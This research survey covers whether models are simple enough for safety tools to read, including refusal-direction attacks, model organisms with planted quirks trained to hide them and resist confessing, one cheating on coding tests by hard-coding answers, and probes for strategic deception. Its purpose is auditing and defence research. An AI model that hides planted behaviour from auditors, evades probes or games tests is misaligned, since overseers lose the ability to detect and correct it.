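Even when a few components reproduce nearly everything a model does on a test set, they may not reproduce what it does on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. One test set used patterns of opening and closing that had appeared in training, but with different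 bracket types. Others used new patterns or deeper nesting. The models were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention head, which determines where to attend by comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at others. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings, found the directions that best summarised them, and projected all queries and keys onto the top few. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. Its predictions often differed on new patterns, which the original handled nearly perfectly. The leading dimensions seem to have captured coarse distinctions, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, while the original relied on finer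 ones to generalise.

They repeated the test on four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions cut agreement with the original to 75% on repeated words in Java, and to as low as 61% in programming languages the model hadn't seen. That head appeared to copy words from earlier in the text. Other heads and other kinds of character showed much smaller gaps, and there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java. These are small models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the gaps may differ in size in large models. Even for a large model, though, whether four dimensions are enough depends on the test prompts as well as the model, and a safety method has to work on prompts that nobody chose in advance.

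### Evidence that large models are simple in some respects

One argument that large models are simple is based on their outputs. These outputs form a table with a row for every possible opening text and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the log-probability of the continuation given the opening. The low-logit-rank hypothesis is that relatively few numbers can approximate this table. Each opening and each continuation gets a vector of d numbers, and the dot product of the two vectors approximates the entry.

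*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) tested a version of this on samples of text and several modern models. The tables' singular values fell off roughly as a power law, i^(−α) with α above ½. The squares of such a series have a finite sum, so the number of dimensions needed for a given relative accuracy levels off as the table grows. Syla and Li's lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), add that the structure is absent in untrained models and emerges during pretraining. It is also strong enough that one can generate a continuation for a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts.

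According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a model with exactly this property is essentially equivalent to a much simpler model called an input-switched affine network. This network keeps a single hidden vector and updates it at each step with a linear map and a shift. The current token determines both.

This is surprising evidence of order in large models, but only limited reassurance about detection. The rank is low for such an enormous table, but Syla and Li estimate that capturing much of the structure still takes about 10,000 dimensions. A power law also has a long tail, so an approximation that is accurate on average could miss rare behaviours, which are often the ones a safety method has to catch.

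Refusal looks much simpler, because shifting a model's activations along a single direction can nearly reverse it. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) used the refusal direction reported by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 to attack three chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters and thousands of activation dimensions. In Llama2-7B-Chat, shifting activations along this direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 3% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 100%. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 11%.

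Teo and colleagues also argue that abstract concepts become this simple only in wide models. They gave prompts describing pleasant or unpleasant situations to models of different sizes and plotted the activations on the top two principal components. In the last layer, the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters in the models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped heavily in the smaller ones. Linear probes were also clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions. This suggests that a small model can be the messier one for a given concept. But the models came from different families and differed in much besides width, so the experiment can't show that width was the cause.

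Teo and colleagues also changed the number of dimensions directly, by inserting a layer near the start of each chat model that compressed the activations into half as many dimensions and then expanded them again. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. Under attack, the modified Llama model refused 95% of harmful requests, compared with 55% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the extra layer. The figures were 82% and 0% for Gemma, but only 23% and 8% for Qwen. In a plot of the modified Llama model's top two components, safe and unsafe prompts were no longer separated.

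That fits the idea that reducing the dimensions breaks up the simple linear representation of safety, but a two-dimensional plot can't rule out a clean separation along some smaller component. If the idea is right, cutting a model's dimensions could make a safety-relevant property harder for a linear probe to find, which complicates the usual expectation about test models.

### Evidence that one direction is not enough

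A direction that switches refusal off isn't necessarily the only one involved. The third model Teo and colleagues attacked, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, still refused 41% of harmful requests under the same attack, down from 92%. The attack may have used a poor direction or strength, or refusal in that model may depend on more than one direction; the result doesn't show which. A direction that controls refusal can also be poor at detection. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, the refusal direction classified individual prompts about as well as guessing.

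Models represent some concepts in more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible features. Roughly, a feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be. Both models arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months of the year around another, and a circle can't be split in either way.

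Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate. When asked to add a number of months to a starting month, Llama got 143 of 144 problems right, Mistral 125, and GPT-2 only 10. GPT-2 has the circle too, so having it isn't enough to solve the problems. Interventions on the circles in the two larger models supported the view that the circles were part of the computation.

Linear probes can still extract a lot of information from circular features. If the seven days of the week sit in order at the corners of a regular heptagon, a linear probe in that plane can separate any one day from the other six, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. Circular features are therefore good evidence against the claim that every concept is a single direction, but only weak evidence that large models are messy, because a circle needs only two dimensions.

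The better theoretical reason to expect mess is that a model could use superposition to store many more features than it has dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a layer can store m features in some multiple of k² log m dimensions, if at most k features are active at once and a linear probe must be able to read each of them to within a small error. They also proved that no arrangement can use far fewer dimensions.

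In outline, the first half of the proof gives each feature a random vector of length 1. Among m such vectors, the largest overlap between any two is about √(log m / d). When a probe reads one feature, each other active feature adds an error of at most roughly this size, so the total error stays below ε if the largest overlap is below ε/k. That requires d to be about k² log m / ε².

If the number of features active at once (k) is fixed, the number of features a layer can hold can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions (d), and doubling d roughly squares that number. With a linear method of reading features, doubling k requires about four times as many dimensions. With a nonlinear method, the requirement grows only in proportion to k, so a model could hold features that its later layers can use but that a linear probe can't read reliably. These are limits on what is possible, so we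 can't infer from them how many features any real model stores.

Garg and colleagues' framework also helps explain how a direction can control a behaviour but detect it poorly. The vector that a feature adds to the activations can differ from the vector that best reads the feature. A good probe vector must be nearly at right angles to the vectors that *other* features add, and the feature's own vector may not meet that condition.

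### Simple for which property, on which inputs?

Overall dimensionality can be high when one property is easy to detect, and low when it is hard to detect. In the idealised calculation with 1,000 equally noisy dimensions, the participation ratio was about 930, yet a nearly perfect linear probe existed. The opposite case can arise in just two dimensions, with the same gap of 6s between the true and false clouds. The noise has standard deviation s along the line joining the clouds, but 100s in the other dimension, which resembles a massive activation unrelated to the label.

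The participation ratio of this second model is about 1.002, almost the lowest possible. Yet the median random direction scores an AUROC of only about 0.52, compared with 0.999 when the noise was equal in both dimensions. The mean-difference recipe typically scores about 0.51, even with a hundred examples per class, because chance differences along the noisy dimension outweigh the real difference. A probe that accounts for the noise ignores that dimension and scores above 0.9999. Real massive activations are concentrated at particular tokens, so a probe that reads a different token may avoid the problem. Still, a very low participation ratio doesn't guarantee that almost any probe will work.

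Compressibility can also differ between properties within one model. In the Llama model that Teo and colleagues compressed to half its dimensions, true and false statements still formed separate clusters, as did pleasant and unpleasant situations, but the clusters for safety merged.

A developer therefore can't tell from a frontier model's size or overall spectrum whether a given probe will work poorly on it. Refusal may be close to one-dimensional in a model where strategic deception is not, and knowing about refusal reveals little about deception. Even for refusal, the developer would need to measure dimensionality on the kinds of prompts the model will receive in use, since Friedman and colleagues' four dimensions also looked sufficient until the patterns changed.

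## Are models trained to misbehave on purpose too easy to interpret?

Many are, at least for tools that compare a model with the version it was trained from. Researchers usually plant a quirk by training the model briefly on one subject, which tends to shift its activations in the same direction on every input, even when the network as a whole is messy. But some training methods produce models that researchers can barely interpret with current tools, and careless training can damage a model in ways that may hide the quirk.

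### Reading the topic from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false claim, such as one about how to bake cakes, from synthetic documents written as if the claim were true. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Another six had learned to play a guessing game in which they had to hide a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

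Suppose an auditor has one of these organisms and the original model, but doesn't know the quirk. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the quirk and recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. At each position, they subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the texts. If fine-tuning had affected only inputs related to the quirk, the five resulting vectors would be close to zero.

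They turned the vectors into words in three ways. The logit lens feeds the vector directly into the model's last step, which converts activations into scores for possible next tokens. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that repeats one token after another, so the model tends to continue with a token matching the vector. Steering adds the vector to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests.

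In a model trained on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic across types of model organism and base models.

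To test whether this would help someone who didn't know what to look for, the researchers gave GPT-5 the token lists and some steered answers, let it send five prompts to both models, and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of at least 2 usually meant that GPT-5 had named the broad topic. It earned this on 91% of the organisms with the token lists and steered answers, and on 39% without them, even with 50 prompts. A grade of at least 4 required specific details, and GPT-5 earned this on 30% of the organisms with the lists and answers and 1% without them. The method therefore reveals the topic of the training much more reliably than exactly what the model learned.

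The trace also remained readable in a harder comparison. For five false claims in each of two models, Minder and colleagues used the version from before chat training as the baseline instead of the original chat model. The measured difference then included everything chat training had changed, but GPT-5 did about as well as before. When they applied the method to ordinary chat training alone, they found little or no readable trace, perhaps partly because chat training has no single topic to find. Even so, the method's success on nearly all the organisms is little evidence that it would work on broadly trained models.

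Why would a model think about cakes when it reads an unrelated web page? Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by leaning towards cakes all the time, and nothing in the training penalises it for doing so elsewhere. To test this, they removed the shift from the organism's activations. With δ as the average difference vector, they replaced each activation h_tuned with

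h′ = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, so the new activation matches the original model's along δ and the organism's in every other direction. In all three models tested, this change made the organism worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In two of them, it also made the organism better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, where fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that swapping in the original model's values along other directions was disruptive too.

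### How little training has to change

If one average vector can reveal the training topic, the planted change may be very simple. The extreme case is a rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of two vectors, ΔW = baᵀ, to a weight matrix. For any input x, the matrix's output changes by (aᵀx)b, so the input scales the change, but the change is always along b.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, confirmed that one such adapter is enough to make Qwen2.5-14B broadly misaligned. After they trained it on risky financial advice, it gave a much higher share of harmful answers to eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times. They then trained it on good financial advice. About 40 examples removed the misbehaviour, and a second round of bad advice did not bring it back. However, the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers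 matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

They also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. The turn appeared in the first round of training but not in the later ones, and it didn't consistently track the model's behaviour. So even when the planted change is as simple as it can be, an internal signature found in one training run may not reliably indicate the behaviour.

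Low-rank changes can produce broad, useful abilities as well as planted misbehaviour. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model, using a rank-1 adapter for each weight matrix they changed. On three benchmarks, this achieved 73–90% of the improvement from training all the weights. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full training. The result doesn't show that ordinary training makes only small changes, because Ward and colleagues imposed the rank restriction, and their adapter still had 448 separate components across the network.

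*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of the available capacity a planted behaviour uses. It released 56 larger model organisms based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from transcripts of conversations demonstrating it, and the other half from synthetic documents describing it. All of them then received further training to stop them confessing. The adapters that installed the behaviours had rank 64, so each weight matrix could change along up to 64 directions.

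Other researchers later measured how evenly AuditBench adapters used those directions. They used the stable rank, the ratio of total energy to top-direction energy, which is 1 when the whole change lies along one direction. Most values in the adapter they plotted were between 1 and 2. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports a stable rank of about 24 for an ordinary fine-tuning update. The two cases differ in model and training method, so the gap only roughly indicates how concentrated a planted change can be.

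They then deleted everything except the strongest direction in each matrix and asked the model 15 questions inviting it to confess. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85–98% of the models trained on documents, depending on how they had learned not to confess, but for only 18–38% of those trained on transcripts.

The researchers hypothesise that the strongest direction encodes the behaviour and weaker ones encode the training against confessing, so truncation removes the effect of that training but leaves the behaviour. They haven't verified this. The gap between the two kinds of model could also have a simpler cause. Before the training against confessing, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%, presumably because the documents had described the behaviour in words. Undoing the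 later training can't make a model confess to behaviour it was never able to describe.

Truncation also seems to depend on the model having only one secret. The same researchers tried it on a model organism that another team had trained to exploit 52 biases. Its weight changes had much higher stable ranks. Keeping one direction revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three directions revealed three of them.

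### The same quirk, trained in seven ways

The difference between documents and transcripts suggests that the training method affects how easy a quirk is to read, but AuditBench wasn't designed to isolate this effect, because its models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about 1 billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

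They used three kinds of training data. With the first two, transcripts and synthetic documents, the model learns to imitate the text, as in AuditBench. The third is pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They used each kind both alone and mixed in equal parts with unrelated data, which gives six methods. All six add the quirk to a model that has already finished normal training.

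The seventh method, integrated DPO, is closer to how a flaw might enter a real model. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the preference stage of OLMo's training, which uses about 378,000 pairs of answers, but changed or added some pairs to favour the quirk. These pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data.

A model that shows its quirk more often will usually be easier to interpret for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all the models trained on the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. The rate was about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. The researchers also trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so LoRA's restriction can't explain their results.

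They examined the 61 organisms with four tools. They used the first two, steering and the logit lens, much as Minder and colleagues had. The third, the Jacobian lens, is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform the activations. The fourth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. For steering and the oracles, a language model that didn't know the quirk had to guess it from the output. For the two lenses, a judge that did know the quirk picked out the relevant tokens, which is an easier test. In the main experiments, all four tools worked on the difference between the organism and the model it came from.

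Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in nearly every case. The logit lens results were less consistent, and for Italian food the integrated DPO version was not among the hardest to interpret.

Distillation made the quirks even harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues used each organism as a teacher and trained a clean copy of the *other* base model on its answers. They switched base models because a student can pick up a teacher's traits through hidden signals in unrelated text when both start from the same model. They made 96 of these students and matched each one to its teacher in how often it showed the quirk. The table shows the average share of activation oracle readings that were correct.

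| How the model acquired its quirk | Read correctly |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average over trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from teachers trained with DPO after normal training | 6.0% |
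| Distillation from teachers trained with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

The lowest figures may reflect almost no signal, because the researchers scored readings of one quirk against the description of another and estimated that false matches could reach 6.4% at one layer. So an oracle could read a good share of the directly trained models but almost none of the students of DPO teachers, even though those students showed their quirks about as often as the directly trained models did.

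Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained model organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student doesn't inherit that style, because it learns from answers the teacher wrote in its usual style. This explanation would fit Minder and colleagues' finding that a constant feature of the training data leaves a constant shift in the activations, but nobody has tested it directly. A student that is hard to interpret also isn't necessarily realistic, since a naturally acquired flaw might leave a larger or smaller trace than the students have.

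Apart from the low scores for integrated DPO and distillation, few patterns held. The order of the training methods from easiest to hardest to read changed between quirks. The two base models had similar orders for Italian food but quite different ones for the cake facts. Changing only the source of the training data also mattered. Submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were harder to read than those trained on adapted real ones. Training on the same data in a different order made little difference, which is some evidence that the other differences weren't accidents of a single run. But the researchers checked this only for the cake facts, which were hard to read in most versions anyway.

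### Does mixing in ordinary data help?

If planted quirks are readable because the training data is all about one thing, diluting the data should make them harder to read. Minder and colleagues tested this on three of the false claims, keeping 40,000 synthetic documents and adding between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding just 4,000 weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name the topic. They recommended training model organisms with as much unrelated data as possible without losing the quirk.

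Szablewski and colleagues mixed in equal amounts of unrelated data and did not see the same consistent benefit. In eight comparisons between OLMo organisms, mixing clearly lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two, clearly raised it in two, and left it about the same in four. Logit lens scores tended to fall with mixing, but many were too low to distinguish from noise.

Minder and colleagues didn't hold the strength of the quirk constant. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text removed nearly all of the trace, but the model also came to believe the false claims less, so some of the apparent benefit of mixing may have come from a weaker quirk. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their other two models the trace faded with much less loss of belief. Szablewski and colleagues, by contrast, changed the amount of training to compensate for mixing's effect on the quirk's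 strength. Their OLMo cake model trained with mixed DPO data was trained on about 6,750 examples of the quirk, and the unmixed version on about 2,700.

The choice of tool doesn't explain the disagreement either. Wang and colleagues tested Szablewski and colleagues' document-trained cake models with a version of Minder and colleagues' Patchscope test. About 25% of the tokens were relevant to the quirk in the mixed version and 22.5% in the unmixed one, so mixing hadn't helped by that measure. These models were trained on fewer than 1,000 documents about cakes, compared with 40,000 in the earlier study. Perhaps mixing matters most when a model has had enough narrow training to overfit badly, though nobody has tested this.

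Mixing in chat data can also introduce new artefacts. Wang and colleagues trained organisms with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. In all six comparisons, adding chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. One chat dataset was full of formatted text, and models trained on it used bulleted lists in 11% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original. The activations of these organisms had little readable trace for the chat data to remove in the first place.

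Wang and colleagues recommend a different remedy, which is to move the organism's weights part of the way back to the original's:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism.

In the model organism they describe in most detail, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as in the full organism, and it fell below their threshold only at 0.6 or less. Moving towards the original model raised accuracy on medical questions from 82% of the original's level to 97%. For a LoRA adapter, this only requires multiplying the adapter's contribution by q, so it takes almost no effort to try.

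### Damaged models can be harder to read

A model organism may be unrealistic without being easy to interpret, because training a quirk into a model can also harm its other abilities. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, describes tests on three published sets of organisms, including AuditBench. Most of the models did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But they were often worse than the original models at following instructions, and their preferences between outcomes were less consistent.

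One AuditBench model built on Qwen3-14B used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, while the original Qwen3-14B always did. Document-trained Qwen models also leaked their training data. In 15.2% of about 18,600 responses, they mentioned the fictional AI system or company from the documents without being told to play that role. In a sample of 300 of these responses, 41% were unrelated to the prompt's topic.

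Commenters disputed how serious this is. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, and that its main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter argued that most of the benchmark losses were small or expected, since a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well. That seems a fair objection to calling the models broken, but it doesn't explain the leaks, which would make an auditor's job unrealistically easy.

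Wang and colleagues tested whether general damage to a model organism affects how easy it is to interpret. They measured knowledge with MMLU and chat quality with MT-Bench. They also measured how often a judge could tell the organism's reasoning on maths problems from the original model's, and how many Patchscope tokens revealed the planted behaviour. One might expect organisms that stay close to their original models to be harder to audit.

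Wang and colleagues found the opposite for one tool, the logit lens. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo organisms, it produced more quirk-related tokens in models with higher MMLU scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76 after allowing for differences between the quirks. The correlation was 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for natural reasoning. For these results, Wang and colleagues applied the lens to the organism's activations without subtracting the original model's. They found no significant relationship when they did subtract them, or for activation oracles with or without subtraction.

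This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from few models, and the 95% interval for the main correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.92. The correlation also came mostly from a difference between two groups of models. Those trained with DPO kept more of their abilities and were more readable by logit lens than those trained to imitate text. Damage from imitation training might have hidden the quirk, or DPO might have caused both differences independently.

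A second experiment helps separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues took 80 published organisms, each trained to follow a hidden rule about whether to buy a car, and retrained the original model on each rule with DPO. The published organisms had lost some chat quality, and their reasoning had become very unnatural. The logit lens improved most where retraining restored the most knowledge and chat quality. In one organism that usually rejected BMWs, the BMW token's average rank in the lens's output improved from about 23 to about 8 on the BMWs it rejected.

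Comparing the same rule before and after retraining is important here. When Wang and colleagues compared different organisms, more capable ones seemed easier to audit with almost every tool. But the same was true for an auditor that saw only ten of the model's decisions and no internal information, and the model's general knowledge can't explain that. The cause was the complexity of the rules. A simple rule is easier to guess and also does less damage to the model when a researcher trains it in. After they controlled for complexity, the correlations between capability and ease of auditing disappeared.

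Even the before-and-after result appeared only with the logit lens and, less reliably, with one of the eight other methods. In the medical organisms, the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. Those biased by race revealed more about the bias when they had kept more medical accuracy, while those biased by gender revealed less when they had kept more chat quality. So damage can make a test harder, but it does not do so consistently.

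This also complicates the ranking of training methods, because one organism can be a hard test for one tool and a comparatively easy one for another. Integrated DPO was among the hardest methods for oracles and steering, which use differences from the original model. Yet of the five submarine models Wang and colleagues examined, the integrated DPO model gave the highest score when they applied the logit lens directly to its activations. A plausible explanation is that gentler training leaves a smaller difference to detect but does less harm to how the model represents words. Even the highest score was tiny, with quirk-related tokens receiving less than a thousandth of the probability.

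### Auditing without the original model

The strongest results so far all require access to the model from before the quirk was added. Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools that use only the organism's activations. Their auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, which could talk to the organism and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. When it could only talk to the organism, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts.

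The five white-box tools, which use the model's internals, were activation oracles, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering. They helped most on document-trained models with the milder training against confessing, where the auditor's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same later training, it stayed at about 34%. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained models with a stronger method that explicitly penalised confessions. On those models, the white-box tools lowered the auditor's success rate by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for transcripts.

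White-box tools sometimes helped a lot. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. However, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with a tool that needed no access to the internals and used another language model to write many varied prompts. Tools of this kind performed best overall, and the most successful had a 58.0% success rate.

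Organisms can also be too easy for those tools, which never look inside the model. The tool that scored 58.0% asked the organism to continue raw text, which is close to how document-trained models had learned their behaviours. It found over 80% of the behaviours in those models, but its gains were modest on transcript-trained models and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confessing. Under Arcadia Alignment's note, independent researchers described a related tool that collects many responses and picks out those to which the organism assigns much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. They reported an average success rate of 73% on AuditBench and said the tool found almost all the behaviours in the document-trained models.

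The low white-box scores are partly due to how the auditor used the tools. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and a more capable auditor would probably close some of it. Because the scores measure the tool and auditor together, they could understate how much information the tools provide.

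Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that the information is weaker without the original model. Activation oracles and the logit lens did better on the differences between the organism's activations and the original's than on the organism's activations alone, wherever the scores were high enough to distinguish from noise. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on 12 of the Gemma organisms. Even when they compared each organism with its original, only one scored above the noise on unrelated prompts, and only slightly.

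Developers normally keep earlier versions of their models, so they could often make such a comparison for a late stage of training. It would be less useful for a flaw that developed gradually during pretraining, because there is no clean version from just before and everything else in the model was changing too. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier they enter a model, but their experiments can't confirm this because integrated DPO changed only the preference stage. Their models were also probably too small for sophisticated behaviour, and a fondness for Italian food may leave a very different trace from a strategy of deceiving testers.

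## Do probes for deception and harm keep working on larger models and realistic behaviour?

Probes generally work better on larger models, as long as someone trains a new probe for each model. Realistic behaviour is harder for them. Probes that detect lies a model was instructed to tell have often done much worse on lies it learned to tell in training. Newer probes have narrowed this gap, but they still miss many of these lies at false-alarm rates a developer could tolerate.

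### Retraining a probe as models grow

The most systematic evidence on model size comes from Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026). They trained probes on 20 base models (models not trained to chat) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used between 32 and a million labelled examples.

Wu and Wei had to build their own data first. In many public safety datasets, the label can be predicted from the words alone, and a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model came close to its best score with 32 labels. Other datasets had so few labels that the probe was still improving after using them all. When a dataset is too easy or a model is too compressible, good and bad recipes both score near the maximum.

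The six datasets consist of minimal pairs, which are two examples that are identical except for the text that determines the label. One dataset pairs true and false statements, such as that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the Marine Corps (false). The other datasets cover assistants that agree with false claims, content that breaks a stated policy, harmful requests, and harmful requests placed inside jailbreak text or documents that an AI agent reads.

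Wu and Wei measured each probe by its error, E = 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe. With plentiful labels, the error settles at a floor that depends on the size of the model:

E(N) = A N^(−α).

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls as models grow. Wu and Wei fitted this law to seven Qwen2.5 models for the true and false statements. They used a probe design from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that reads every layer and scores every token. They found A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so each doubling in model size cuts the predicted error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest.

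With a limited number of labels, D, the law becomes

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

The term 0.5 − E(N) is the gap between the error from guessing and the floor, and the fraction B / (B + D√N) is the share of that gap that remains. B is constant within a model family and is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. The fraction falls to one half when D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway to its floor. For example, a Qwen2.5 model with 16 billion parameters would have a floor of about 0.08, and the law predicts an error of 0.29 with 850 labels and 0.11 with 10,000.

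When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance and the largest needed only 240. The law with a single constant predicts about 4,800 and 400, so it understates how steeply the requirement fell with model size. Its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.030 and a maximum error of 0.115.

In the idealised calculation earlier, a probe needed more labels when there were more noisy dimensions, but that calculation kept the distance between the classes fixed. In these models, the classes presumably moved apart faster than the noise grew. Part of the reason may be that larger models know more facts. If a model has never learned where Darnell served, no probe can tell from its activations that the Marine Corps statement is false. But factual knowledge can't easily explain the whole trend, because the error on the harmful requests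 also fell with model size.

Increasing model size helped much more in some families than in others. The last column below shows how much larger a model would have to be to halve the error if its family's trend continued.

| Family | Models tested | Error after each doubling in size | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | × 0.76 | about 6 times |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | × 0.79 | about 8 times |
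| Qwen2.5 | 7 | × 0.86 | about 24 times |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | × 0.89 | about 60 times |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | × 0.93 | several hundred times |

Any two points fit a power law, so the two OLMo models can't confirm that the error follows one. The Ministral trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested. A developer shouldn't apply either law's constants to a different model family.

Within a family, the laws are useful for planning. When they were fitted on the smaller models, they predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models. They also helped to choose between probe designs. For Qwen2.5-32B, they predicted that a simple linear probe on the last token would do better with fewer than 9,300 labels, and that the design that reads every layer would do better with more. The actual crossover was at about 9,100.

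In all these experiments, Wu and Wei trained a new probe on each model they tested and never applied a small model's probe to a larger one. The results are therefore good evidence that the training method works on larger models, but they don't show whether a trained probe would transfer. The training and test examples also came from the same dataset, and the models were only reading them, not lying or pursuing goals of their own.

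### Lies told on instruction and lies learned in training

Results on lying models have been less consistent. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, using activations from pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

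Another early approach needed no examples of deception. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI built "quirky" language models that gave wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They recorded the models' activations on trusted prompts and flagged inputs whose activations looked unusual. This detected the untruthful answers with an AUROC of about 0.95. A name in the prompt is as sharp a cue as the year was for Anthropic's sleeper agents, so the anomaly was probably large. When EleutherAI extended the work in 2024, it reported very good results on many tasks but not all. Its more elaborate methods, which tracked how internal components affected the output, didn't consistently beat simple statistics on the activations.

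Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested size and realism separately. For size, they asked 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, trivia questions that the models could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. They compared four detectors:

- a language model that judged the whole transcript, including the written reasoning
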